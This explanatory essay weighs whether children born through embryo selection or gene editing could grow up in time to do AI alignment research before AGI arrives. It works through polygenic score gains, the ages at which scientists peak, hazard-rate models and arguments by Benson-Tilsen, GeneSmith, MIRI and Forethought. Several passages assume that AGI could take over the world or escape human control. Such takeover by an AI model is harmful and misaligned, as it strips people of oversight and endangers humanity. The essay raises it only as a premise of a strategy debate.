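# The age at which scientists do their major work, and when genetically enhanced children could do research

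## What the question is and what it depends on

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a clinic fertilises eggs outside the body, can now choose among their embryos partly by predicted intelligence. Researchers are also working on techniques that might raise a child's intelligence by much more. Some people hope that children born using these methods will solve scientific problems that no one has solved yet, above all how to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe. But the children would first have to grow up and learn a field, and AI is advancing quickly.

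Genetically enhanced children would come in time to help with research only if they started doing important work before AI could do the same work itself. The year they start is their birth year plus the age at which they first do important research. For example, a child born in 2027 who makes a first important contribution at 33 makes it in 2060. That is fifteen years too late if AI can do the work by 2045, but it leaves the child fifteen years to be useful if AI takes until 2075. These dates are invented for illustration, and people dispute all of them. An enhanced cohort is the children born in a given year after selection or editing meant to raise cognitive ability, and the lag is the number of years between their birth and their first contributions to research.

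### Choosing embryos and changing them

Embryo selection means choosing which IVF embryo to implant based on its DNA, in this case for higher predicted cognitive ability. The clinic takes a few cells from each embryo, a laboratory reads the DNA, and the parents choose the embryo with the best prediction to implant first. Nobody alters the DNA, so the couple could have had the same child by chance. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, doctors at first picked whichever embryo looked healthiest, then began testing for severe disorders such as Down syndrome, and only later ranked embryos on many small genetic differences at once. A couple usually has about five embryos to choose from, but may have as many as ten.

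The ranking relies on a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many DNA variants in a person's or embryo's genome. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and test results of very large numbers of people to see how strongly each variant is associated with higher or lower results. In Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, a group of statistical geneticists explains that a score works partly by predicting a person's ancestry and the home their parents provide. A couple's embryos are siblings and share both, so the score distinguishes between them less well than between strangers. A summary of one sibling study, *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence*, attributes about half of the predictive power to differences between families. The scores also work considerably worse for people without European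 ancestry.

Embryo editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, or of the cells it is made from, so that the child carries the change in every cell. Editing could in principle add variants that neither parent has, which selection cannot do, but it faces practical obstacles. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on the science of 2016 and 2017, the writer Gwern Branwen points out that each edit adds little, that current techniques can make only a few edits at a time, and that an edit can damage DNA elsewhere in the cell. Also, a variant that helps to predict intelligence may merely sit near the one that affects it. Parents can still use such a variant to rank embryos, but editing it would not raise the child's intelligence.

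### What parents can buy in late 2026

Live Science (2026) names four companies that already offer polygenic selection of embryos: Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus. Nucleus explicitly includes intelligence in its testing, along with height, eye colour and some 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*. Gene editing of embryos is much less developed. In September 2026, the New York company Origin Genomics was still testing its technique on cells and was targeting genes that cause disease (Stein 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

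How much selection should raise a child's measured intelligence, on average, follows from a short formula:

gain in IQ points ≈ 15 × r × i ÷ √2

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, which measures how widely people's results spread around the average of 100. The term r is the correlation between the score and tested intelligence. The term i is how far the best of several random draws from a bell curve is expected to exceed the average: 1.16 standard deviations for five embryos, 1.54 for ten, and only 2.5 for a hundred. Dividing by √2 accounts for siblings' scores varying less than strangers' scores. Because i grows slowly with the number of embryos, a more predictive score helps more than a few extra embryos do.

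*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani and colleagues, 2019) estimated a gain of about 2.5 IQ points, assuming five embryos and the polygenic scores available at the time. By the formula, that gain corresponds to a score that explains roughly 4% of the variation in intelligence. Nucleus now says its own score explains about 19%, as Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports, and calculates that the best of ten embryos would beat an average one by about 7.2 points. The formula gives nearly the same result. The company also gives a figure of 14.3 points, but this is the expected gap between the highest and the lowest of the ten, so it applies only to parents who would otherwise have implanted the lowest.

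*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical article in the genetics newsletter The Infinitesimal, reaches a surprisingly similar figure of 6 points for ten embryos. But this is its estimate of the most that an ideal score of this kind could deliver, so Nucleus is in effect claiming to have passed that limit already. Branwen put the ceiling at 9 points, but he estimated that real patients would gain only 0.39 points in one IVF group and 0.68 in another, using the scores of 2016 and allowing for embryos lost to abnormalities, freezing, failed implantation and miscarriage.

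All of these figures are calculated. Nobody has followed a group of selected children to adulthood and tested them; Nucleus checked its model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a British medical research database. The average gain is also a poor guide to what any one family can expect. When Carmi Lab looked at height in large families, with ten children on average, the child with the top score had grown up to be the tallest in only a quarter of them, and scores predicted height more accurately than intelligence. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's own watchdog, concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could tell which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. The company will appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). The American Society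 for Reproductive Medicine had advised in December 2025 that polygenic screening lacked enough evidence to be offered as a clinical service.

A few IQ points make little difference for most purposes, but they may matter for research at the frontier. It draws on people at the far end of the distribution, and a small shift in the average changes their number a good deal. On a standard bell curve, one or two people in a thousand have an IQ above 145. If the average rises by 7 points and the spread stays the same, five or six do, which is about four times as many. Still, it would take a thousand selected children to get those five or six, and only some of them would want to be scientists.

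This is why hopes for larger gains depend on methods that do not yet work in people. One is to turn ordinary body cells into eggs, which would give a couple hundred embryos instead of five. Branwen estimated that this would likely add one to two standard deviations, or 15 to 30 IQ points, and that it was more than five years away when he wrote. The upper end looks too optimistic for intelligence. With 500 embryos and a score as accurate as Nucleus claims, the formula gives a gain of about 14 points. A gain of 30 would need a score that explained nearly 90% of the variation.

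In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would turn the best embryos back into stem cells, make eggs and sperm from those, fertilise them, select again, and repeat the cycle perhaps a dozen times before anyone became pregnant. The gains would add up to many standard deviations, well outside the range in which anyone knows what the variants do in combination. Branwen allowed more than ten years for this and thought it might take decades. The children who could be born soonest would therefore differ least from other children, because the method that might produce large differences cannot be used yet.

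### Three ages that are easy to confuse

The other half of the lag is the age at which a scientist starts to contribute, and writers often confuse first publication, first major contribution and peak. Suppose a chemist is born in 2027. In 2050, at 23, she is one of six names on a paper from the laboratory where she is a student. In 2061, at 34, she publishes a result that changes how other people in her field work. She later produces several more such results, clustered around 2070, when she is 43. Confusing these milestones can change the answer by up to twenty years.

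Estimating when genetically enhanced children could do major research requires the peak age, at which a researcher is most likely to make a major contribution. This is a better guide to when a whole cohort would produce most of its work than the age at first paper, since a first paper mostly shows that someone is in training. The peak age matters if the problem needs hundreds of mature researchers, but it overstates the wait if one breakthrough from the quickest of them would be enough.

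Research on scientific careers uses two measures that are similar to these ages but not the same. Onset age is the average age at which people who make major discoveries become active in research, estimated from career data. Academic age is the number of years since a scientist's first publication, so the chemist's was 11 when she made her first major contribution. Using a finding about academic age in the sum requires adding the scientist's age at first publication.

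Past careers may also be a poor guide to future ones. Scientists made major discoveries at later ages as the twentieth century went on. One explanation is the burden of knowledge, the idea that each generation must learn more than the last before it can add anything new. If that is right and continues, children born now will take longer to reach their major work than the scientists in the historical data did.

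### Why AI sets the deadline

Most of the reasons people have wanted cleverer scientists have no deadline, but AI introduced one. The first well-known analysis of the subject was *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), by Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following fifty years, with larger effects possible over several generations. They thought that eggs and sperm made from stem cells could change this outlook by making very large effects possible.

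Shulman had worked on the paper while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI. When MIRI announced the preprint in *New Paper*, it said that iterated selection might be almost the only way to raise human intelligence enough to change the odds that safe AI comes before unsafe AI, assuming that whichever comes first arrives this century. The only alternative it named was running a copy of a human brain on a computer.

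Behind this is some people's view that alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend, most lacks a small number of extremely able minds, and that more money or staff would not make up for them. One possible reason is MIRI's suggestion that building AI is easier to divide among many workers than making it safe. When a problem is hard to divide, adding people helps little and the ability of the best few matters more. MIRI also saw a risk in the same premise. A cleverer generation might be wiser about AI, but it would also include people who wanted to build it, and their work would be easier to speed up than safety work. MIRI said it did not know whether the overall effect would be good or bad.

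Forecasters rarely predict the exact event that this calculation depends on. Many predict artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions differ, so each forecast has to be read with its own definition. Other forecasters predict transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. AI might be able to do alignment research some years before it met either definition, or it might transform the economy while people still had to supply the hardest ideas. The deadline would also arrive if somebody built a powerful system that nobody could control, because alignment research would then come too late, whoever did it.

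Nobody knows in what year AI will become able to do this research, so we can use a hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard rate were a steady 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, a child with a lag of thirty years would have about a 21% chance of finding the work still undone, and a child with a lag of twenty years would have about a 36% chance. At a steady 10%, the chances would be about 4% and 12%.

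Some people think genetically enhanced children will come too late, because AI will do the research, or make it impossible for anyone to do, before the children are old enough to help. Others agree that the children will probably be late but think they are worth having anyway, because the forecasts may be wrong and even a small chance of help with so large a problem is valuable. Still others expect enhanced children to do important work at a much younger age than ordinary scientists do, which would shorten the lag.

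## The case that enhanced children will come too late

Many people who think enhanced children will come too late don't object to enhancing them. The blogger Tim Urban asked Elon Musk why he went into brain implants, through his company Neuralink, instead of genetics. "Genetics is just too slow," Musk replied in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017), because a human takes twenty years to become an adult and "we just don't have that amount of time."

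The argument has three premises:

1. A child needs twenty years or more to grow up and train before doing any research, and money can do little to shorten this.
2. The methods that would make a large difference do not work in people yet, so the children who would help most will not be born for some years.
3. AI that can do the research, or that ends people's chance to do it, will arrive before those two periods are over.

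Even with an optimistic figure for the second premise, the total wait is long. GeneSmith, a pseudonymous writer whose company works on making many gene edits at once, once gave about even odds that a strong method would work within three to five years. If one were ready at the end of 2031, the first children would be born in 2032 and would begin research between 2052 and 2057. People who raise the objection typically expect AGI within a decade or two, by 2046 at the latest.

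The second premise matters because the people who most want enhanced researchers want very large gains. According to Mother Jones (2026), the mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen concluded after seven years of work on AI safety at MIRI that neither he nor anyone else alive was clever enough to solve the problem. He now promotes genetic enhancement. His survey *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* set a goal of many people with intelligence seven standard deviations above the average, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. He has since described his target as an average IQ of around 175 for the children of parents who want it. Nucleus, by its own calculation, offers about 7 IQ points to parents with ten embryos, so the children who could be born next year would fall far short of what he thinks the problem requires. Children who might meet his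 target can't be born until biologists learn to reliably put a cell with the chosen genes into the chemical state from which a healthy baby develops.

Benson-Tilsen accepts much of the objection. He uses "reprogenetics" to mean choosing or changing the genes of future children, and in *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026) he writes that it is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years. By AGI he means a system that can improve itself and would probably take over the world soon after it was built. GeneSmith has also agreed that gene editing will probably not help unless AI development pauses. He wrote in *Use “Epilogenics” instead of “Eugenics” in most circumstances* that his "greatest fear" is that the children will not have enough time to grow up.

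Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI, regard enhancement as a promising use of the time a halt would provide. But *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website, says that enhancement is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development". They add that even a large number of enhanced researchers might need years or decades to solve alignment once they had started. On that view, a cohort that entered research in 2052 might not finish until the 2060s or 2070s, which would be too late even if AGI arrived well after the dates most objectors have in mind.

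### What the stated waits measure

People give different figures for the wait, partly because they time different events. An early version of the argument on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, allowed about 25 years for the first children to finish their education and have an effect at work. (Its author expected that molecular nanotechnology, rather than AI, would overtake them by building materials and machines atom by atom.) A 2026 reply to Benson-Tilsen on the EA Forum estimated that an enhanced child would take 20 to 25 years or more to become an active researcher. Both figures are for starting research, so they are closest to the age at first publication.

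Of the shorter figures, GeneSmith's "more than 15 years" and Musk's twenty are the time the children need to grow up. Benson-Tilsen gives a built-in delay of at least 15 or 20 years before they can help at all. All three refer to a point earlier than a first major contribution, and even further from the peak age.

Most people who make this argument therefore understate it. The imaginary chemist in the previous section published her first paper at 23 and her first major result at 34. If careers like hers are typical, the usual estimate of a 20-to-25-year wait becomes 30 to 35 years, and the 2032 cohort does its first important work in the 2060s. Enhanced children would have to start about ten years younger than other scientists just to bring the wait back down to the usual estimate.

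Safety testing could lengthen the wait further. Benson-Tilsen thinks that genetic methods probably do not need a full trial, from embryo to adult, because billions of living people already show which variants go with higher ability. One critic replied that those people provide evidence about small differences, and that measuring the side effects of combining many variants would take decades. If regulators agreed with the critic and waited for a first group to grow up healthy before allowing larger changes, the strongly enhanced children would be born about twenty years later than the calculation above assumes.

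### Whether the argument has cost the field money

Benson-Tilsen says that funders have told him several times that they will not pay for this work because AGI is coming too soon for it to matter. He adds in the *FAQ*'s comments that tens of other people have given short timelines as a main reason for doubting that it would help. He thinks funders should say how confident they are, since a 90% chance of AGI within twenty years is a much better reason to refuse than a 40% chance.

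He does not name the funders or the sums, and he wants more money for the field, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. One person who replied to him estimated it at roughly zero and blamed the law and social stigma instead. GeneSmith has described a project to turn stem cells into embryos. The project lacked $4 million for tests in primates. He suspected that people with the money had not heard of it, and that one large donor had become too concerned about its image.

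Longreads (2026) lists Peter Thiel, Sam Altman, Marc Andreessen and Vitalik Buterin as backers of both embryo-editing startups and AI. At least some of the investors hope for children brilliant enough to outsmart AI. But preventing disease is a main aim of these startups, and an investor can want that, or a profit, without believing the children will grow up in time to help with AI.

### Enhancing adults instead

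A method that worked on adults would remove the first premise, because an adult researcher has already grown up and trained. This is why GeneSmith took up the idea of editing genes in adult brains, which he had earlier put aside as impossible. Recent progress in AI had made him think there might be little time left.

*Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (GeneSmith and kman, 2023) proposes editing genes in adults' brains with a delivery method borrowed from covid vaccines. A doctor would inject tiny bubbles of fat into the bloodstream, each carrying instructions for making a gene editor. A molecule on the surface of each bubble would let it pass from the blood into the brain. Cells there would take in the bubbles, build the editor and use it to replace variants linked to lower intelligence with their alternatives. The patient might need many rounds,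 because each variant changes IQ by only about 0.2 points.

They estimated that, with the data of 2023, this could raise an adult's IQ by about 6 points, roughly what Nucleus offers parents now. They assumed that half the intended edits would succeed in an average brain cell, and that an edit would do half as much in an adult as in an embryo, since some genes matter mainly while the brain is forming. (The activity of one such gene falls about eightyfold between the second trimester of pregnancy and age 27.) With some smaller losses, edits worth 30 IQ points in an embryo would have 21% of that effect in an adult.

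GeneSmith and kman calculated that the gain could exceed 100 points if researchers had DNA and test results from three million people, instead of about 135,000, and could make 2,500 edits. But the most simultaneous edits they cited from a published experiment on human cells was 31, not counting edits to many copies of a single gene, and that experiment used a type of cell that is unusually easy to edit. Other biologists who discussed the proposal doubted either that anyone could deliver the editors throughout a living brain or that editing would do much once the brain had developed. In his *Overview*, Benson-Tilsen puts the optimistic ceiling at two or three standard deviations, well short of his goal.

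Brain implants are the other main candidate. Musk wanted them so that people could merge with AI, not to produce better alignment researchers, but he too chose them for speed. He told Wait But Why that people without disabilities would be able to use them in eight to ten years, between 2025 and 2027. The technologist Ramez Naam, who also spoke to Wait But Why, thought it might take 50 years before such people even started getting them. If Naam is right, implants would take longer than raising a child. Benson-Tilsen estimates that a major effect on problem-solving would need more than a million connections to the brain, while the implants he surveyed have fewer than ten thousand. Electrodes also tend to kill neurons where they go in.

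His general reply, in the *FAQ*, is that nobody has a proven way to make adults much cleverer, and that finding one would take many experiments done one after another. Each trial on a volunteer might take a year to produce a single result, which would be hard to interpret because people get better at intelligence tests with practice. Animal experiments would help little except in checking safety, because no measure of animal intelligence carries over well to people. He concludes that adult enhancement would take decades to develop without an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He says he could easily be wrong, and that he would probably join such an effort if one existed.

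This reply supports enhancing children less than it seems to. An adult method could take twenty years longer to develop than a method for embryos and still produce working researchers first, because its users would already be grown up. If a strong embryo method is five years away, an adult method that took 25 years would arrive just as the first children were starting out. So even if an adult method is decades away, either route could be quicker. Someone who expects AGI within fifteen years can also agree with everything Benson-Tilsen says about adults and conclude that neither route will work in time.

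### Working on AI directly, or waiting for it

Others would spend the money and effort on AI safety itself. They argue that the researchers already exist, and that producing better ones is a slow and indirect way to reach the same goal. Some add that alignment is a young field with a small budget, so its lack of success so far is weak evidence that ordinary people can't do the work. GeneSmith agrees that clever people working on the problem now are the most likely to solve it, but he wants other plans in place as well.

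People who think no one alive can solve alignment reject this argument. Benson-Tilsen compares the task to asking the ancient Greeks to reach the Moon in fifteen years. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, people's belief that they have a solution is not yet good evidence that they have one. This disagreement about difficulty matters more than the dates. Enhanced children are unnecessary for alignment if ordinary researchers can solve it in ten years, but if they can't, spending more on those researchers may not bring a solution any closer.

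The 2026 reply on the EA Forum proposed leaving enhancement until after safe AI exists. Its author argued that an aligned superintelligence could develop the biotechnology faster and more safely than people could. Waiting makes sense for anyone who wants healthier or cleverer children for their own sake. But it doesn't help someone who thinks only enhanced researchers can make AI safe, since on that view safe AI would never be built without them.

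Yudkowsky and Soares would stop AI development first. A halt of several decades would make the third premise false and give the children time to grow up and work. The podcast host Liron Shapira supports Benson-Tilsen's approach but doubts that it will gain much traction before AGI arrives, according to Doom Debates (2025).

### What evidence can settle

All three premises are empirical claims, but some are much easier to check than others. Nobody disputes that children take most of two decades to grow up. The careers of past scientists can help show how long children must then train. Laboratory experiments over the next several years will show whether the stronger methods work in cells and animals. The date of AGI's arrival can only be forecast, and even people who follow the field closely differ by decades.

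Whether enhanced children would come too late also depends on what happens when AGI arrives. If it takes over the world, as Benson-Tilsen expects, a scientist who is nineteen at the time will have missed the chance to help. If it arrives gradually and people keep control of it, the same scientist might still be useful, although AI might by then do most of the research.

People who agree on the odds that enhanced children will arrive in time could still disagree about whether the work is worth funding, and evidence can't settle that disagreement. If the chance were one in twenty, one person might fund the work because the stakes are so high, while another might spend the money on something more likely to succeed. Benson-Tilsen's main reply, based on a hazard rate, is that having enhanced children even a few years sooner is valuable when nobody can rule out AGI arriving late.

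Enhancing embryos also differs morally from enhancing adults, because an adult can weigh the risks of an experimental treatment and refuse it, while a child has to live with a choice somebody else made before birth. Benson-Tilsen answers that parents already make many such choices. But he is uneasy about society wanting children for the sake of a task, and he thinks society should mostly judge the technology on other grounds, such as whether it is good for the children.

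## The case for enhancement even if the children are probably late

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen concedes in the *FAQ* that enhanced children would be almost totally useless if AGI came within 15 years, but he thinks people who hear "probably too late" give up on the idea too quickly. He calculates that getting enhanced researchers ten years earlier would lower the chance that AI destroys humanity by about one to five percentage points, even on forecasts that put AGI well before the children grow up. He also doubts that anyone should be confident in such forecasts.

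### What ten years would be worth

Let h be the hazard rate for AGI. If h is the same every year, the chance that AGI has not come by year n is (1 − h)ⁿ. Now suppose that enhanced researchers would make the world safe from AGI in year 50, and that more effort today would bring this forward to year 40. The effort changes the outcome only if AGI would have arrived between those two dates. If AGI comes before year 40, the plan fails either way, and if it comes after year 50, the plan succeeds either way. The gain is therefore:

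(1 − h)⁴⁰ − (1 − h)⁵⁰

The difference is about 5 percentage points (12.9% minus 7.7%) if h is 5%, and about 1 point (1.5% minus 0.5%) if h is 10%.

Year 40 of Benson-Tilsen's calculation is 2066, counting from 2026. On the optimistic schedule in the previous section, the first strongly enhanced children would be born in 2032 and would be 34 by then, so the calculation leaves them time to train. It also uses forecasts that are bad for his case. A steady 5% chance of AGI each year gives even odds that it arrives in under 14 years, and a steady 10% gives even odds in under seven. Under either forecast, AGI will more likely than not arrive before the children are useful by his own account, so the whole gain comes from the small chance that AGI takes several decades.

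*The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022) proposed a simpler rule, in which the gain is roughly f × n. Here n is the number of years saved, and f is the chance, as seen from today, that AGI ruin comes in one particular year around the time the plan would finish. Because f already allows for the possibility that ruin came earlier, it is lower than the hazard rate. With a steady hazard of 5%, the world has only about a 10% chance of getting to year 45 without AGI, so the chance that AGI arrives in that year is about 0.5%. Ten years at 0.5% each gives 5 points, which matches the longer formula. Using the hazard rate for f, which is an easy mistake, would give 50 points, ten times too much.

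The 2022 post also modelled the research. For the first 20 years after someone develops a strong method, the enhanced people have no chance of solving alignment. They then have to get through ten stages of inquiry, one after another, each of which takes two years on average. On average they finish 40 years after the method appears, when the oldest of them are about 40. With a 5% hazard, Benson-Tilsen got these results:

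| Method ready in | Instead of | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10 years | 2.3 points |
| 5 years | 15 years | 4.2 points |
| 10 years | 15 years | 1.8 points |
| 10 years | 20 years | 3.2 points |

If AGI has a 3% chance of arriving each year, having the method in 10 years instead of 15 adds 3.1 percentage points to the chance that the enhanced researchers finish before AGI arrives. But the plan would usually fail even with the head start. If the annual chance of AGI is 5%, the researchers would finish first about 10% of the time if the method were ready in five years, and about 8% of the time if it took ten.

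### How much of the gain survives

Benson-Tilsen assumed that ruin is certain unless the plan succeeds, and that the date of AGI doesn't depend on how the plan goes. His model also gives the enhanced researchers about a 93% chance of solving alignment within 50 years of the method's appearance. He wrote that readers should scale the results down if they think the researchers might fail or that ruin might be avoided without the plan, and that some might doubt whether anyone could speed up the plan by five or ten years. In *New cause area*, a March 2026 post recommending enhancement to charitable donors, he calls some of these assumptions "rather questionable".

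Scaling down reduces the gain a lot because the discounts multiply. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that enhanced researchers could solve the problem, and a one-in-two chance that nothing else would have prevented ruin. The 5-point gain then falls to about 0.8 points. If there is also only a one-in-two chance that the extra money brings the method forward by ten years, the gain falls to about 0.4 points. These fractions are invented, but not especially pessimistic.

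The steady hazard rate matters at least as much. It implies that after twenty years without AGI, someone should think it exactly as likely in the next year as they did at the start. Many people who expect AGI soon instead believe that current methods will either succeed within a decade or so or stall, which would put most of the risk in the next ten years. The table below shows how the gain from finishing in year 40 instead of year 50 changes if the hazard is higher for the first ten years and 5% after that.

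| Yearly hazard, first ten years | Chance of AGI within ten years | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 65% | 3.0 points |
| 20% | 89% | 0.9 points |
| 30% | 97% | 0.2 points |

The gain is proportional to the chance of getting through the first decade without AGI. The hazard after that matters much less. If the annual hazard is 20% for ten years, the gain stays between 0.8 and 1.1 points for any later hazard from 1% to 5%. So Benson-Tilsen's figure of about a percentage point is roughly right even for someone who is almost 90% sure of AGI within ten years, if they accept all his other assumptions. If they also apply the one-in-three and one-in-two discounts, the gain falls to about 0.15 points.

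The calculation also can't show that enhancement is the best use of the money, because it doesn't estimate how much the same amount would reduce risk if spent elsewhere.

The independence assumption could be wrong in either direction. AI tools might speed up stem cell research, and then the enhanced children would be born earlier in the futures where AGI is also close. But the enhanced people might make AGI arrive sooner.

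### What a pause would be for

The hazard rate depends partly on what people do, and Benson-Tilsen considers a halt to AGI research a top priority. He asks what people would do with the time a halt provided. *The Problem*, a post on LessWrong, calls for nobody to build superintelligence at least until there is a scientific consensus that it can be done without destroying humanity. Such a halt would have no set end date, and someone would have to do the work needed to reach that consensus.

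He also expects some research to continue during any halt. What he calls "Red" research trains very large systems using ideas that already work, while "Blue" research looks for new ideas. Governments could find and regulate the data centres that Red research needs, because these use so much power and so many chips. Blue research needs little more than ordinary computers and people to talk to, so he thinks a ban probably wouldn't stop it. Over the years, its results would make AGI easier to build. He compares a pause to bailing out a leaking boat, which only helps for long if somebody is also patching the hull.

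Suppose a ban cut the hazard from 5% a year to 1%. The chance of reaching year 40 without AGI would rise from 13% to 67%, so enhanced researchers, who had been unlikely to be ready in time, probably would be. But if nobody found a lasting solution, a 1% hazard would still add up to a 63% chance of AGI over a century. A pause makes enhancement much more likely to help, and enhanced researchers could use the pause to look for a lasting solution. Benson-Tilsen says that if the world has only one long-term solution, reaching it a year sooner is worth as much as making the pause last a year longer.

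This reasoning is strongest for people who share his view that ordinary researchers can't solve alignment. People who think ordinary researchers could solve it in thirty years already have a reason to support a pause, which is to give those researchers time. The pause would also have to be very long. If governments stopped AGI research in 2030 for twenty years, a child born in 2032 would be only 18 when it started again.

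In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord says he thinks a ban on superintelligence and a treaty on it between the United States and China are both possible. If he is right, the time to start work on enhancement is before the ban, because waiting until the ban was in force would use up some of the time it provided. Benson-Tilsen says he regrets not starting on enhancement ten years earlier, when he was working on alignment.

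### A backup plan

*How to Make Superbabies* (GeneSmith and kman, 2025) makes a similar case in less technical terms. GeneSmith thinks there is a more than 50% chance that AI takes over the world before the first generation of enhanced children grows up. In most possible futures, he expects gene editing to have no significant effect on the outcome. But in perhaps 10% to 20%, he thinks it will become the most important technology in the world, because AGI takes a long time or is delayed by a disaster or a war. A constant 4% to 5.5% chance of AGI arriving each year would give about the same odds of forty years without it, so his picture is close to the milder of Benson-Tilsen's two.

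His main argument is that nobody has a backup plan. If researchers find that they can't control a superintelligence, they have nothing else to wait for that would solve the problem. He proposes a generation of exceptionally able people as the backup, and thinks it strange that this isn't already the main plan. He estimates that tens to hundreds of millions of dollars would pay for significant progress.

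GeneSmith doesn't explain how he arrived at the 10% to 20%, and when he wrote this he was about to seek $8 million for his own gene-editing company. One of the futures he imagines is a war between the United States and China in which nobody can protect their chip factories. Such a war would delay AI, but it might also close the laboratories and fertility clinics that the plan depends on.

### Weakening the motive to build AGI

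Benson-Tilsen thinks that enhancement could also help long before the children grow up, by giving people less reason to want AGI. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), where HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, he points out that people mostly justify building AGI by its expected benefits, such as cures for diseases, longer lives and cheap energy. If many brilliant people were going to provide those things, there would be less need to gamble on a machine that might kill everyone, and developers would find it harder to defend the gamble in public. A credible plan might have some effect even before any of the children had achieved anything.

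He does not claim to know how large this effect would be, but he writes in the *FAQ* that it is "presumably not very large," since many people who work on AI want money, power or status and would find another justification.

One person who replied to *New cause area* didn't think the prospect of enhanced children would make people less eager to build AGI. They argued that people are trying to build AGI because they think they can, and because they expect it to be cheaper than clever humans, easier to control and available much sooner. This seems right about the companies. A firm that expects AGI to cure cancer in ten years is unlikely to wait forty years for enhanced biologists to do it. The prospect of enhancement may have more influence on voters and governments. If they were considering a global ban on AGI, somebody would object that it meant giving up a cure for cancer, and it would help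 to have another way of getting one to point to.

The effect could also go the other way. Benson-Tilsen himself suggests that AI developers might hurry if they feared that enhanced people would overtake or stop them. A government might do the same if a rival country had an enhancement programme and would not share it. Nobody has measured either reaction, so the size of this possible benefit is unknown, and it could arguably be a harm instead.

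### Which future to plan for

Benson-Tilsen borrows the card-playing term "out", which means a card that would turn a losing hand into a winning one. A player who is far behind should play as if that card is coming, because nothing else will win. If AGI comes in five years and alignment is as hard as he believes, there are hardly any outs, so he gives more weight to futures in which there is time for something to work.

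*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research group Forethought, examines this kind of reasoning more generally. It separates the probability of a scenario from its "leverage", meaning how much good a given strategy would do if that scenario came true, and compares futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It argues that longer timelines give people more time to build up money, staff and understanding, in reply to some people's argument that the shortest timeline deserves the most attention because the danger is greater and fewer people are preparing for it. It also points out that some work for the long term has to start now, because something is lost by waiting.

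According to Forethought's note, efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably have the most leverage if AI research is automated in two to ten years. Researchers who can start immediately are best placed if automation comes early in that range, and funders are best placed if it comes late. Efforts to make the future better, assuming there is no takeover, probably have the most leverage if automation takes more than ten years. Forethought calls the note rough and says it is not very confident in the methods.

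The note supports Benson-Tilsen's general principle that strategies with a slow payoff are worth most if AI takes longer. But enhancement is slower than any strategy in the note. One of its slow strategies is outreach to high school students, who could be working within a few years. The note's longest scenario ends in 2045, when a child born in 2032 would be 13. She could contribute only if people's own work still mattered for many years after AI research was fully automated.

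Forethought also expects that if AI takes longer to arrive, governments and other funders will have spent more on preventing a takeover, and the risk will probably be lower. Benson-Tilsen's calculation leaves this out. In his model, ruin is as certain in year 45 as in year 5 unless the enhanced researchers succeed. If Forethought is right, the world is most likely to manage without enhancement when AI arrives late enough for enhancement to help.

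In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty matters even more for what people do collectively than for what each person does alone. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that work aimed at the possibility of an early transformation has special advantages, but he rejected blanket advice to work only on projects that produce results soon.

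Benson-Tilsen applies the same idea to enhancement. He argues that if every funder separately decides that alignment research is the better bet, enhancement gets almost nothing, even though a sensible overall plan would include some of it. He asks whether a person would rather be the 3,000th to work on AI safety or the third to work on speeding up enhancement. These are his own rough figures, and being third is an advantage only if the project can succeed. Still, the portfolio argument requires accepting much less than his other claims do, since someone could agree with it, put 2% of their money into enhancement and still believe that the children will probably be late.

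### Whether enhanced people would speed up AI

MIRI worried in 2014 that a smarter generation would include people who wanted to build AI. Benson-Tilsen discusses this worry in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, where he looks for the best reasons to think he is wrong. He doesn't believe all of them, but some make him hesitate.

One expands on MIRI's point that work on AI capabilities is easier to speed up than safety work. Researchers who want to make AI more powerful can run many experiments at once, see what works and combine the results. He thinks most of the important problems in alignment will show up only in systems that don't exist yet, so researchers learn less from experiments, and each newcomer has to understand why many earlier ideas failed before contributing. Alignment also depends more on patience, judgement and a willingness to find flaws in one's own ideas, which selecting for intelligence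 might not increase much. Meanwhile, AI companies offer money and status, and young people are already joining them despite the warnings.

He concludes that alignment research benefits mainly from having more people of extreme ability, while capabilities research also benefits from having more people of moderate ability. The embryo selection that parents can buy now offers a gain of around 7 IQ points, by Nucleus's own estimate, which would produce many more moderately able people than geniuses. If his reasoning is right, the children who could be born soonest might help capabilities research more than alignment.

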